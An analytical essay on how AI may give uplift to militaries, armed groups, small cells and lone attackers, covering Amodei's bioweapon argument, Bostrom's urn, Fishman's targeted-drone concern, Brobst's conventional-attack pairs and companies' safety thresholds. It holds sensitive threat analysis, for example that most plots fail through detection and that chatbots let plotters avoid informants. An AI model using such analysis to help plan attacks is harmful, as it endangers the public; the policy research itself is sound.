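# How AI changes who can commit violence, and at what scale

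## Actors, scale of violence and what uplift means

Armies already use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort surveillance data and propose targets to commanders. Drone builders add AI that recognises and follows objects, and anyone with a phone can ask a chatbot questions that used to require an expert. Security researchers, AI companies and governments disagree about whether AI mainly strengthens those who are already powerful or gives new abilities to people who had few.

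In *AI and the New Blueprint of Terrorism* (March 2026), Brian Fishman argued that AI makes violence on a "nearly unthinkable scale" more likely and also opens new options for narrowly targeted attacks. He expects it to raise the abilities of everyone from sophisticated militaries to people acting alone. Fishman directed research at West Point's Combating Terrorism Center and later led Facebook's work against terrorists and hate groups. He also co-founded Cinder, which sells safety infrastructure to AI developers, and he discloses that commercial interest.

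His claim is a broad forecast. Targeted violence means an attack on chosen people or places, limited in physical scale. Mass-scale violence means one attack or campaign that kills thousands of people or more. AI companies sometimes set much lower thresholds. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company manages severe risks, sets a threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident. A large bombing could exceed that threshold and still fall far short of mass-scale violence.

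### The range of actors

A great power's military has more money, specialists and staff than any other actor. According to *Strategic Terrorism*, by the technologist Nathan Myhrvold (2013), the American project that built the first nuclear weapons employed 130,000 people at its peak and cost more than $2 billion, or over $26 billion in 2013 dollars. Fear of reprisal and the risk to its own side restrain such a state. The United States left the biological weapons it developed in the 1960s out of its war plans because they had a short shelf life and might have harmed friendly troops, according to Jonas Sandbrink's *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023). Sandbrink notes that the Soviet biological weapons programme also suffered because large teams are hard to coordinate in secret.

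Smaller states have government budgets, territory and some trained scientists, but less of each than larger states. Iraq had the same trouble with secret teams. It made biological weapons but never used them, probably because it was unsure they would work and feared retaliation. Myhrvold worries more about poor and isolated states such as North Korea, because he thinks a government with little to lose has less reason to hold back.

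An armed group is an organised violent actor that is not a state, such as an insurgency, a terrorist organisation or a cartel. It has people willing to fight, practical experience and usually some money, but seldom much industry or laboratory science. Some armed groups already use AI. *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Antonia Juelich, 2026) reports that the Nigerian jihadist group Boko Haram has integrated AI into combat and daily operations.

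Restraint varies a great deal among armed groups. Myhrvold argues that states can hardly deter them, since a group without a known address has little to fear from a counterattack. This argument leaves out another source of restraint. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) points out that groups with close ties to a local population depend on it for recruits, resources and legitimacy, which indiscriminate killing puts at risk. The Japanese doomsday cult Aum Shinrikyo had no comparable local support to lose. Although it had ample funds and a lead scientist with a doctorate in virology, its biological attacks on Tokyo caused no casualties. Its 1995 nerve-agent attack on the city's subway killed 12 people by Myhrvold's count, far fewer than the cult intended.

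The members of a small cell rely on one another's silence. Each new member adds labor and perhaps a skill, but is also another person the police can watch or turn into an informant. The cell can spend only what its members can raise without attracting notice, and it may have no wider following whose opinion it must consider.

Lone attackers, who plan and carry out violence without an organisation's direction, can keep their plans more secret than any other actor, but they have nobody to ask for help. Kempkey and colleagues note that a printed manual cannot answer follow-up questions. A human mentor can, but every conversation with one risks reaching an informant. A chatbot can answer these questions without another person learning of the plot, although a company that runs the chatbot on its own servers may notice.

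People who work alone can be highly skilled. US investigators attributed the 2001 anthrax letters to a single scientist who worked on biological weapons. Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", had a doctorate in mathematics, and his mail bombs killed three people over nearly two decades. A large militia may have no member with the training of one disaffected researcher, so an actor's size and skill need separate treatment.

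### Two senses of "strategic"

Writers on terrorism use "strategic" to mean two different things, and arguments about AI often mix the two. Myhrvold mostly uses it to mean physical scale. He classes the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the Madrid and London bombings as tactical, and reserves "strategic" for killing on the scale that nuclear or biological weapons could produce.

*Strategic Terrorism*, a 2007 article by Peter Neumann and M.L.R. Smith, has the same main title but uses the term for a campaign that works through political and psychological effect. The attackers try to alienate the authorities from their citizens, then to provoke a response that helps the insurgent cause, and then to use the emotional impact of the violence to put across their own political message. The strategy can work with very few deaths, but it depends on the stronger side feeling restrained from using its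 full force. Neumann and Smith regard that dependence as its main weakness.

The 2001 attacks are tactical in Myhrvold's scheme but strategic in the other usage, because they led the United States to invade Afghanistan, which is about as large a political effect as a terrorist organisation has ever had. Myhrvold is not consistent, since in a passage on modern communications he says that terrorist attacks have become "major strategic tools in the geopolitical game", which can only refer to their political reach. It is clearer to use "physical scale" for deaths and destruction, and "strategic effect" for a change in the course of a war or of politics.

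Fishman's two examples rest on this distinction. Nuclear weapons changed world politics because one device could cause so much destruction. The AK-47, a cheap and durable assault rifle, also changed world politics, although no single rifle does much damage. Myhrvold partly explains how. Guerrillas with small arms could inflict only tactical-level casualties, but they could harass much larger armies and occasionally embarrass a superpower into abandoning a war, and some of them went on to govern.

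The Soviet Union and the United States armed and backed many of those guerrillas, so the rifle was only one cause among several. It still shows that a technology can have strategic effects without raising the physical scale of any one attack, but we can't tell from it whether AI will do the same.

### Uplift and its baseline

Uplift is the extra ability an actor gets from AI beyond what the same actor could do with other available means, such as web search. A chatbot that repeats the contents of a library book may produce alarming text and almost no uplift. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, express the idea as a ratio:

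U = performance of people with AI ÷ performance of people without AI

An uplift value of 1 means AI made no difference, and a value of 5 means people did five times as well with it. To measure uplift, Vaccaro and colleagues want at least three conditions in each experiment. Some participants work with ordinary tools, including search engines, and others have the same tools plus the AI model. The model also attempts the task alone, so that researchers can distinguish collaboration from a person passing on the model's answer.

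The ratio is easy to compare across tasks, but it doesn't show the starting point. A rise in success from 1 per cent to 5 per cent gives a ratio of 5, and so does a rise from 15 per cent to 75 per cent, which is far more worrying. If nobody succeeds without AI and somebody succeeds with it, the ratio is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat an infinite ratio as a flag for a new capability that deserves the closest scrutiny. In a small trial this could be misleading, because an eleventh person might succeed without AI even if the first ten failed.

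Researchers also cannot ethically ask volunteers to build a weapon, so they use safe stand-in tasks and have to argue that success on those predicts success on the real task. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists the difficulty of running such studies, along with the material barriers to making weapons, among the reasons the practical effect of AI on biological and chemical risk remains so uncertain.

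Measured uplift also depends on the baseline. OpenAI compares a novice using its model with a novice who has unlimited access to the tools of 2021, before ChatGPT existed. For its threshold on novel chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the safety policy of the company that makes the Claude models, gives the example of a world with access only to the best AI models of 2023. The same model could therefore show substantial uplift against OpenAI's baseline and less against Anthropic's.

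Fixing the baseline in the past shows the total change. If developers compared each new model only with the one before it, every step might look small even as the total became very large. But when developers decide whether to release another model, a present-day baseline matters more. An attacker who can already download an equally capable open-weight model (one whose files anyone can copy, run and alter) gains little from another.

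### Raising the floor and raising the ceiling

The capability floor is what the least skilled actors can do, and the ceiling is what the most skilled can do. Fishman gives the example of computer programming, where AI has made strong teams extraordinary and has also let people who were not engineers build software. He argues that raising the floor is as revolutionary as raising the ceiling.

A higher floor mainly increases the number of possible attackers, because it puts existing kinds of harm within reach of more people. A higher ceiling makes new kinds of harm possible, perhaps for only a few laboratories or armies at first, and defenders may have nothing ready against them.

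Sandbrink argued that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, would help the whole range of actors by explaining existing knowledge and guiding laboratory work, but would not raise the ceiling of harm much. Biological design tools, which are trained on biological data and help design proteins and other agents, would raise that ceiling for sophisticated users. He worried most about combining the two, because a language model that lets ordinary users operate a design tool could make that level of harm widely accessible. He was writing in June 2023 and called the risks largely speculative.

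AI companies make the same division in their rules. OpenAI has one tier for a model that gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats, and a higher tier for a model that enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat. Anthropic separates people with basic technical backgrounds from well-resourced teams, such as a programme with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities. It is concerned that AI could replace one of the perhaps few hundred world-leading specialists such a team would otherwise have to recruit, and so help it develop weapons with consequences comparable to COVID-19 or worse.

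In these documents, a "novice" has some technical training, unlike most of the general public. OpenAI means anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and Anthropic gives an undergraduate science or engineering degree as its example. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (September 2026), a review, gives some support for this choice. It suggests that people with university-level biology may gain more from AI than complete beginners, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Beginners still lack tacit knowledge, the skill that comes from practice and that written instructions do not fully convey. Specialists mostly gain speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting. If this is right, people between beginners and specialists may get the largest uplift.

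### Attempts, successes and severity

Ability is only part of what determines harm, since most people who could commit an act of violence never try. Kempkey and colleagues use a standard formula from risk assessment:

Expected harm = attempt rate × success rate × severity

The attempt rate is how often actors try an attack, the success rate is the share of attempts that succeed, and severity is how much harm a success does. Kempkey and colleagues apply the formula to catastrophic terrorism, but it fits small attacks equally well. AI could move each factor:

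- Attempts could become more common if AI gives private guidance to people who had no one to ask, or merely convinces them that a difficult attack is within their reach.
- More attempts could succeed if AI improves plans and helps attackers to correct their mistakes.
- Each success could do more harm if AI helps to design worse weapons or to coordinate larger attacks.

Kempkey and colleagues think that both attempted and successful attacks planned with AI are likely to become more common as the technology advances. They are less sure whether these attacks will become more severe, because an attacker must still acquire materials, build something that works and deploy it undetected. They do not estimate the size of these changes.

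Because the formula multiplies its factors, the product stays small if any one of them is close to zero, however much the others grow. An AI that teaches weapon-making perfectly adds little expected harm in a population where nobody wants the weapon. The factors also affect one another. People who try an attack only because a chatbot made it look easy are probably less capable than those who would have tried anyway, so attempts could rise while the success rate falls.

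There are four competing views on where AI changes this picture most. One is that the gravest danger is AI giving a few people the means to kill on a mass scale. Fishman argues that the danger of more frequent and more precise targeted attacks gets too little attention. Others expect states to gain the most, since they have the money, data and weapons to use AI. A more sceptical view is that motive and organisation matter more than AI tools. V.S. Subrahmanian comes close to this view in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* (2026), expecting AI to make propaganda, recruitment and planning easier without transforming terrorism overnight.

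## The case that mass killing by a few people is the gravest danger

*The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay by Dario Amodei, is the fullest recent statement of this view. Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, which sells the Claude models. His company gains if customers believe that AI is very powerful, and the transparency laws he supports would make rivals do what Anthropic says it already does. But the safeguards he recommends cost Anthropic close to 5 per cent of what it spends on running some of its models. His commercial interest is a reason to check his evidence, but it does not show whether he is more likely to overstate or understate the danger.

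### Ability and motive

Amodei argues that mass killing takes both motive and ability, and that one person seldom has both. Someone who could release a plague today probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a promising career, a disciplined personality and a lot to lose. The "disturbed loner" who wants to kill strangers can carry out a school shooting but can't make a pathogen. AI could break this pattern by giving the loner the expert's ability. Amodei worries less about the facts a model can supply than about interactive help, in which a model could guide an average person over weeks or months through a process that would otherwise go wrong, much as technical support helps someone fix a computer.

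Many terrorists are fairly well educated, which seems odd if ability and motive rarely go together. In a footnote, Amodei attributes this to selection. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 experts and 5 in 1,000 other people want to commit an attack that only experts can manage. Every successful attacker will be an expert, even though experts are less likely to want to attack. The reasoning is valid, but it applies only to difficult attacks, and most terrorism takes little skill. If educated people are also common among those who commit simple attacks, ability and motive go together more often than Amodei thinks, and something else must explain why nobody has yet released an engineered plague.

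Skilled people may also be more dangerous than Amodei's account suggests. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*. Such use doesn't prove that anyone meant to build a weapon. Amodei does allow for dangerous experts, and he expects AI to let them do more damage.

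He worries "likely substantially more" about governments and other powerful actors using AI to seize or keep power than about mass killing by small groups. To take power, an actor has to overcome everyone else, so the strongest actors matter most. But weak actors can cause destruction wherever attack is much easier than defence, and there are far more of them to guard against.

### Why biology comes first

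Biology is "by far" the area that worries Amodei most, because some biological agents could kill millions of people if someone released them to spread as widely as possible, and they are very hard to defend against. A contagious agent spreads by itself, whereas defenders have to detect it and then organise vaccination and treatment for huge numbers of people. Unless they are extremely fast, much of the harm happens before they can respond. He hopes that air purification, early detection and rapid vaccine development will reduce the attacker's advantage, but he expects only limited help from them for now.

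He thinks the same reasoning applies to chemical and nuclear weapons and to cyberattacks, though less strongly. AI-led cyberattacks have already happened on a large scale, but they are much less likely to kill people, and he has some hope that defenders can keep pace.

Amodei's most extreme concern is "mirror life", organisms built from mirror images of the molecules that all known life uses. Existing enzymes might be unable to break these organisms down, so they could spread without limit and in the worst case destroy all life on Earth. In 2024 a group of scientists concluded that mirror bacteria could plausibly exist within "one to few decades". Amodei fears that an AI far more capable than any in early 2026 could shorten that time. He admits that the feasibility and effects of mirror life are very uncertain, so it adds little to the case about present-day models.

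### Joy's warning and Bostrom's urn

Amodei took the heading of his chapter on destruction, "A surprising and terrible empowerment", from *Why the future doesn't need us*, an essay in *Wired* by Bill Joy (2000), then chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems. Joy pointed out that nuclear weapons had required rare materials and secret information, and that chemical and biological weapons had usually required large programmes. He thought genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics would require only knowledge, and would make possible what he called "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". He thought it lucky that Kaczynski, the Unabomber, was a mathematician and not a molecular biologist. Unlike a bomb, which explodes once, these technologies could also copy themselves.

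Joy wrote that such abuses were already "widely within the reach of individuals or small groups". No attack of that kind has followed in the 26 years since, so he was wrong at least about the timing. Amodei attributes this to expertise staying scarce even as materials became much easier to get. If that is right, AI could supply the missing expertise, but Joy's mistake is also a reason not to assume that expertise is the last obstacle.

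The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalised the worry in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put them back. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but the urn may also contain a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

Bostrom's main example is "easy nukes". The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. Real atomic bombs turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom imagines a different physics in which a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery are enough. In that world, Szilard can't persuade other physicists to keep quiet without telling them why. If a government bans nuclear physics, the researchers it dismisses start guessing at the reason,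 and foreign scientists find the secret independently. Nobody can rid the world of glass, metal and electricity. Extortionists, nihilists and people who merely want to see what happens destroy many cities. Bostrom concludes that "we were lucky", because human motives are the same in both histories and the only difference is how hard the bomb is to make.

The more harm a single attack can do, the harder it can be to carry out and still threaten everyone. Bostrom describes five semi-skilled people who spend a year making a weapon. If they produce one bulky, low-yield nuclear device, most cities probably survive. But if they produce a biological agent that can kill billions from a single release, he expects civilisation to fall within a few years, because one success is enough. This is a second reason to worry more about biological weapons than about others.

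Bostrom uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for people who would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. He hypothesises that, if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless policing and global governance become far stronger. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population or a halving of global output for more than a decade. Fifteen per cent is over a billion people, so even an attack that killed a hundred thousand would be little evidence for or against his hypothesis. He calls the hypothesis an open question, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

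Bostrom considers constant surveillance of everyone, everywhere, as a remedy for easy mass destruction. Amodei fears that an overreaction to bioterrorism could lead to such surveillance under an autocratic state. The astronomer Milan Ćirković, replying to Bostrom, proposed shrinking the apocalyptic residual through deradicalisation, which would reduce people's motive for mass destruction but not their ability to carry it out.

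### How the number of capable people changes the odds

Bostrom's argument relies on large numbers. If everyone has some small chance of wanting to do something terrible, a big enough group will contain someone who tries. Amodei gives no figures, but he reasons in the same way when he adds up the risk "across millions of people and a few years of time". The calculation is short:

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

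N is the number of people able to carry out an attack, p is each person's chance of trying in a given year, and P is the chance of at least one attempt that year. In the table, p is one in a million.

| Capable people | Expected attempts per year | Chance of an attempt in one year | Chance of an attempt in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1% | 10% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 10% | 63% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 63% | over 99.9% |
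| 10,000,000 | 10 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

A hundredfold increase in the number of capable people is enough to make an unlikely event probable, even though nobody becomes more violent from one row to the next.

The figure of one in a million for p is only illustrative, and the result depends heavily on it. If p were one in a hundred million, the yearly chance of an attempt among a million capable people would be only 1 per cent. Any estimate of p could easily be wrong by a factor of a hundred in either direction, so the formula shows how risk grows with N but not how large the risk is. It also counts attempts, most of which might fail. With p at one in a million, if one attempt in ten succeeded, the yearly chance of a successful attack among a million capable people would be about 10 per cent.

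The formula also assumes that p stays the same as more people become capable. Differences between individuals hardly matter when the chances are small, because the result depends on their total, but a change in the average does matter. Amodei's argument implies that the average would rise, because newly capable people are more likely than experts to want to kill. If 10,000 experts each have a one in a million chance of attacking in a given year, and 990,000 newcomers each have a three in a million chance, the yearly chance of an attack is about 95 per cent. It would be 63 per cent if the newcomers had the same chance as the experts. The average could also fall. If only patient and organised people can finish a project that takes months, even with AI, and such people seldom want to kill, the newcomers' chance might be one in ten million each. The yearly chance of an attack would then be about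 10 per cent.

Violent people often don't decide independently of one another. Amodei observes that mass murder follows fashions: serial killers were common in the 1970s and 1980s and copied famous predecessors, and mass shootings became more common later, with no new technology to explain the change. Bostrom expects that once someone has destroyed a city, the idea will occur to people everywhere. If copying only bunches the same number of attempts together, more years pass without any, but the bad years are worse. For example, if attempts average one a year but always come in groups of five, the chance of any attempt in a given year is 18 per cent, compared with 63 per cent if attempts were independent. If copying adds new attempts, the chance of a first attempt stays the same, but more follow it. A long period without attacks would therefore be weak evidence of safety.

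The need for accomplices also changes the result. If one person among a million is willing each year, a task that needs five willing people would rarely get started unless they could find or recruit one another. AI could matter as much by reducing the number of accomplices an attacker needs as by teaching the science.

### The objections Amodei answers

Amodei thinks most sceptics have underestimated how fast the technology improves. In 2023 they said that everything a model could tell an attacker was already on Google. He replies that this was never true, because search engines don't provide certain key steps or the practical know-how, and that by the end of 2023 models were providing information Google didn't on some parts of the process. His reply counters the claim that models add nothing, but it doesn't show that they add enough to enable an attack, because know-how that nobody has written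 down may also be missing from a model's training data. Trials in which novices do laboratory work with and without AI are a better test than either side's intuition.

Sceptics then said that models offered only theory and could not help anyone through the whole process of getting a weapon. Amodei answers with Anthropic's measurements from mid-2025, which suggested that models were "perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success" in several relevant areas. He doesn't give the original likelihood, so the increase doesn't show how large the danger was. He also says that models without safeguards were probably close to being able to guide someone with a science or engineering degree, but no biology degree, through the whole process. Someone with that training differs from the undisciplined loner in his main argument. Newer models may help more than those measured in 2025, so his reply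 is more convincing as a forecast than as evidence of the danger at that time.

Some critics would rather block biological weapons by means unrelated to AI, above all by making companies that sell synthetic DNA check what customers order. Amodei agrees that governments should require this, but notes that the United States has no such federal rule. He cites a Massachusetts Institute of Technology study in which 36 of 38 suppliers fulfilled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 influenza virus. He is right that screening can't protect people until it is in place. But the study also shows that part of the danger comes from weak controls on materials, which a government could tighten whatever AI companies do.

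The objection Amodei takes most seriously is that killers may lack the motive to use biological weapons. An attack might infect the attacker, doesn't suit the military-style fantasies of many killers, and makes it hard to choose victims. It could also take months of patient work. Amodei calls this "very flimsy protection" because motives change, and a wish to kill as many people as possible "only has to materialize once". He also says that terrorists such as the 11 September hijackers have shown great patience.

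The hijackers are a weak example for Amodei's purpose, because they had an organisation, money and training, and were not loners to whom AI might give abilities they lacked. They do show that patience and a wish for mass casualties can go together, and Bostrom notes that both al-Qaeda and Aum Shinrikyo sought nuclear and biological weapons. Amodei's remark about the motive materialising once also leaves out several conditions, since the motive has to arise in someone who is able to act on it, who goes undetected and whose weapon works. He offers little evidence about what violent people want, and he would bet against an attack happening as soon as one becomes widely possible. But he argues that a modest chance of millions of deaths justifies expensive precautions, and that argument holds even if most of his critics' doubts about motive are correct.

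*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online commentary on OpenAI's safety rules, argues that people will probably misuse AI on a small scale, and others will notice, before anyone misuses it on a large scale. The company could then withdraw the model. Amodei doesn't answer this argument directly. It is plausible for a model that runs on the company's own servers, but nobody can recall an open-weight model. It is also less reassuring for contagious pathogens, because the first successful attack could be the catastrophe.

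### Thresholds in the companies' safety rules

Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023, well before Amodei's essay, so the essay is more an explanation of the policy than a cause of it. The policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The lower one, which covers people with basic technical backgrounds, closely matches his argument. Anthropic revised the higher one, which covers novel weapons, in May 2026 to fit the threat more closely. Version 3.4 of the policy took effect in July and was still current in early December.

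At both thresholds, Anthropic promises at least its "ASL-3" protections, which include classifiers (separate programs that detect and block dangerous output), access controls, rewards for people who report weaknesses, and measures against theft of the model. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, notes that this promise holds whatever competitors do.

Other promises have become weaker. In May 2025 Anthropic described its policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Since February 2026 it has separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and it won't commit to following those recommendations alone. One of them asks developers to make a strong case that their models will not make individuals and small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe.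 Anthropic explains the change by arguing that if careful companies stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace.

Anthropic's use of its bioweapon filters has also had gaps. Ana Maria Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reported that Anthropic had disclosed the lapse in its own risk report. The lapse doesn't show that any contractor sought a weapon, but Amodei's argument relies on these filters.

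OpenAI's tiers for novices and experts, "High" and "Critical" in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), also resemble Amodei's argument, though that doesn't prove he influenced OpenAI. The company was rewriting the framework in August 2026, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). In *Path to Astra*, published that September, OpenAI announced its first model at a Critical level, and the model reached that level in cybersecurity, not biology. This doesn't contradict Amodei, who ranks dangers by how many people they could kill rather than by which arrives first.

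Both companies define these thresholds by what a model enables people to do, not by how many people would want to do it. This is sensible, because a developer can test a model but not the world's population. But it leaves the number of capable people vague. One criticism in the commentary on OpenAI's framework is that "High" could mean enabling 0.01 per cent of novices or all of them. Out of 10 million novices, that would be either 1,000 capable people or all 10 million. If each capable person had a one-in-a-million chance of trying in a given year, the chance of at least one attempt that year would be 0.1 per cent in the first case and almost 100 per cent in the second.

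## The case that more targeted attacks are the neglected danger

Amodei's essay and the companies' thresholds for biological and chemical weapons are mainly about attacks that could kill very many people. Fishman supports precautions against such attacks, and he considers terrorism a less serious AI risk than falling behind geopolitical rivals, helping would-be autocrats, AI systems that act on their own, and novel biological weapons. But he expects ever-smaller groups to hit chosen targets more effectively and from farther away, and he thinks this danger gets too little attention.

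### New options without greater scale

Fishman starts from the premise that terrorism relies on fairly limited violence to produce outsized political and social effects. If a group wants to provoke a government or frighten a community, reaching the right target may matter more than killing ten times as many people. A new technology can therefore matter to such a group, as the AK-47 did, without making any single attack bigger.

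The new option Fishman mainly has in mind is accurate attack from a distance. Advanced militaries have long sought this ability. Terrorists have lacked it and relied instead on ambushes and people willing to die, which is one reason jihadist groups cultivated suicide bombing. A weapon that finds and attacks its target without a human pilot could replace some of those people. Fishman expects AI to make targeted violence easier, much as it has made programming easier. Attempts could then become more common even if nobody became more hostile, because more people may be willing to launch a machine than to die in an attack.

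Fishman sees three practical problems with such weapons. They may aim badly. They are complex and expensive, so a failure wastes resources. And destroying the wrong target has political, social and moral consequences. He thinks these problems restrain states more than terrorists, who often attack unprotected civilians and can accept poor aim and cheap munitions.

Terrorists therefore may not need the best AI. Modest open-weight models can run on simple devices, and anyone can retrain them for a harmful purpose. Fishman doubts that such models could change the front line in Ukraine, where soldiers hide and use countermeasures, but he thinks they could be disastrous among civilians. States are far ahead in developing AI, but he thinks terrorists have the advantage in using crude versions of it.

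Fishman's reasoning is most convincing about poor aim. A failed attack can hurt a small group more than an army, which can send another drone. A cell that has spent its savings on one machine may lose its only chance and attract the police. Fishman's argument therefore depends on the whole weapon being cheap, not only the AI model. The political damage from killing the wrong people also varies. Fishman writes that many groups calibrate their violence carefully, and those that need local support have much to lose. Lone attackers and groups that treat a whole population as the enemy are least restrained by this risk.

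His worry that AI will make violence more discriminating is also in some tension with his claim that terrorists can manage with imprecise models. Both can be true, but a mediocre model makes a large difference only to attackers who want to hit a certain type of person or vehicle. An assassin looking for one particular official needs much better recognition, and someone who would kill anybody in a crowd hardly needs AI at all.

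Fishman expects AI-enabled attacks within the next few years, probably with drones. He recalls that in 2007 he and his colleagues at West Point wondered why al-Qaeda was not using social media more aggressively. Three years later it was doing so in earnest. This is a reason not to be reassured by slow adoption, but weapons could easily take longer because, unlike social media accounts, they cost money and have to be built.

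### Whether anyone is neglecting it

Fishman gives several reasons for the neglect. Security specialists tend to think first about competition between states, especially with China. AI companies see the government as both a customer and a regulator, so it helps them to stress their importance to national security. Much of the danger he describes comes from open-weight models, which receive less scrutiny than the leading companies' own products. He also thinks many technologists judge a weapon by how much destruction it can cause, and so overlook people who seek political change by applying pressure at a few well-chosen points.

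Cinder, the company he co-founded, could gain business if AI developers took his advice to watch for more kinds of abuse. The advice could still be right, but his financial interest is a reason to check what developers do before accepting his claim that they neglect more targeted attacks.

He wrote most of the article in late 2024, and the companies have since published more about ordinary violence. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes training models to refuse help with violent plans, scanning conversations automatically, and having staff review suspicious ones. The company bans users who break its rules and notifies the police when it sees an imminent and credible risk to others. "Neglected" is therefore too strong a word for how OpenAI's written policy treats ordinary violence.

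The complaint is stronger when applied to testing. An opinion article in Time objected that some companies publish tests of whether their models could help cause a pandemic, but don't say whether the same models could aid attacks with chemicals or improvised explosives.

### Incompetent attackers and two pairs of attacks

Fishman is mainly concerned with new weapons. Ryan Brobst, who works on military power at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, worries more that AI will make attacks with ordinary guns and bombs deadlier. In *Overlooking the obvious* (Breaking Defense, September 2026), he points out that terrorists already kill thousands of people a year with such weapons, and that some have begun to consult AI. He argues that technical incompetence and poor logistics are major causes of failed attacks, and that easier access to information can overcome both.

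To show how much is at stake, he compares two pairs of attacks:

| Attack | Deaths, by Brobst's count | What the attackers had |
|---|---|---|
| Boston Marathon, 2013 | 5 | Small, crude bombs and instructions from an al-Qaeda magazine |
| Oklahoma City, 1995 | 168 | A bomb weighing thousands of pounds, military training and manuals |
| San Bernardino, 2015 | 14 | Guns, and two people |
| Paris, 2015 | 130 | Several armed teams and the backing of Islamic State |

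The Oklahoma City bombing killed about 34 times as many people as the Boston attack, and the Paris attackers killed about nine times as many as the couple in San Bernardino. Brobst attributes these gaps largely to knowledge, planning and logistics, all of which AI can help with.

He chose the pairs knowing how each attack had ended, and other cases would count against his argument. In Nice in 2016, one man killed 86 people with a lorry, which took almost no technical knowledge. Two pairs can illustrate his argument but can't show how often better information makes an attack deadlier.

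The attackers in each pair also differed in more than information. Brobst credits the Oklahoma City bombers' military training, and the Boston bombers had written instructions too. When he concludes that "superior access to information" made the difference, he therefore conflates reading about a task with having practised skills. Kenney (2010), in *Beyond the Internet*, found that the internet was good at spreading abstract technical knowledge among Islamist militants but not tacit knowledge. A chatbot may narrow that gap because it can answer questions and help to correct mistakes, which the websites of 2010 could not, but it still can't give anyone practice. In Paris, Islamic State supplied people and weapons as well as a plan, and a better plan would not have given the couple in San Bernardino more attackers.

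All four attacks went ahead, so they are evidence about severity but not about why attacks fail. *Jihadist Terrorist Plots in the United States* (2017), by START, a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland, examined 121 plots between 1993 and 2017. The plotters made a mechanical mistake or changed their minds in only 16 of them. Police, informants, relatives or members of the public wholly or partly foiled 82 per cent of the plots. In this sample, getting caught was a much more common problem than incompetence.

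Incompetence may still explain some of the arrests. Of the 114 plots whose progress the researchers could trace, 30 got no further than trying to acquire the means for an attack. In about a dozen others, the police knew of the plan early on and let it run to the last moment. In most of those cases, undercover officers had supplied weapons that didn't work. A plotter who can ask a chatbot for advice has less reason to approach a stranger who may be an informant. This would reduce one common cause of failure, though a plotter who needs someone to supply the weapon would still have to take that risk.

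START also found that people who acted without outside guidance or face-to-face contact with fellow plotters were behind only 14 per cent of the plots. Yet 63 per cent of the definite or possible "lone wolves" had some success, compared with about a fifth of all plots. Bombings were more common among the foiled plots, and armed assaults among the successful ones. AI advice might therefore add more to bombings, which take more skill, than to shootings, which often succeed without such advice. These figures cover only jihadists in one country, before chatbots were in wide use. They may also exaggerate how often lone attackers succeed, because a person who tells nobody about a plan and then gives it up never enters the records.

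A narrower version of Brobst's argument still holds. AI can make attacks deadlier when the attackers already have weapons, people and some experience but lack a particular piece of knowledge. In his best example, which is hypothetical, militants in Africa capture a Russian heavy machine gun that none of them can operate, and they use AI to translate a manual and an instructional video into their own language. But ordinary translation software might work just as well, so AI could add little.

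### What Fishman and Brobst ask for

Fishman wants to restrict how people use models rather than how companies train them. He asks Congress to state in law that deliberately fine-tuning a model (training it further) to help commit violence is evidence of premeditation. Doing so for a designated foreign terrorist organisation would count as material support, and using a model to choose victims by a legally protected characteristic such as race could bring federal hate-crime charges. He does not want these laws to increase liability for the developers of the underlying models, a position that also suits the companies Cinder serves. Such laws could help prosecutors once they have a suspect but would do little to deter an attacker who expects to die.

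He wants the companies to monitor for smaller-scale abuse as well as catastrophic misuse. Firms that host open models should build teams to track harmful patterns, as the leading developers have done, and researchers should include open models in their safety tests. He also asks developers to consider biological attacks on crops and livestock, since some terrorists may prefer disrupting a society to causing mass death. Likely targets should use electronic countermeasures and discreet physical barriers to defend against drones.

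Brobst wants AI companies to give conventional weapons about the same importance as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones, to hire specialists in terrorism and conventional arms, and to weigh how likely a threat is as well as how bad it would be. He also wants stronger filters on requests about conventional weapons, especially requests to translate technical manuals or design replacement parts. His most far-reaching proposal is for companies to help police and intelligence agencies find accounts used for illicit activities, even if the conversations do not immediately break the companies' rules.

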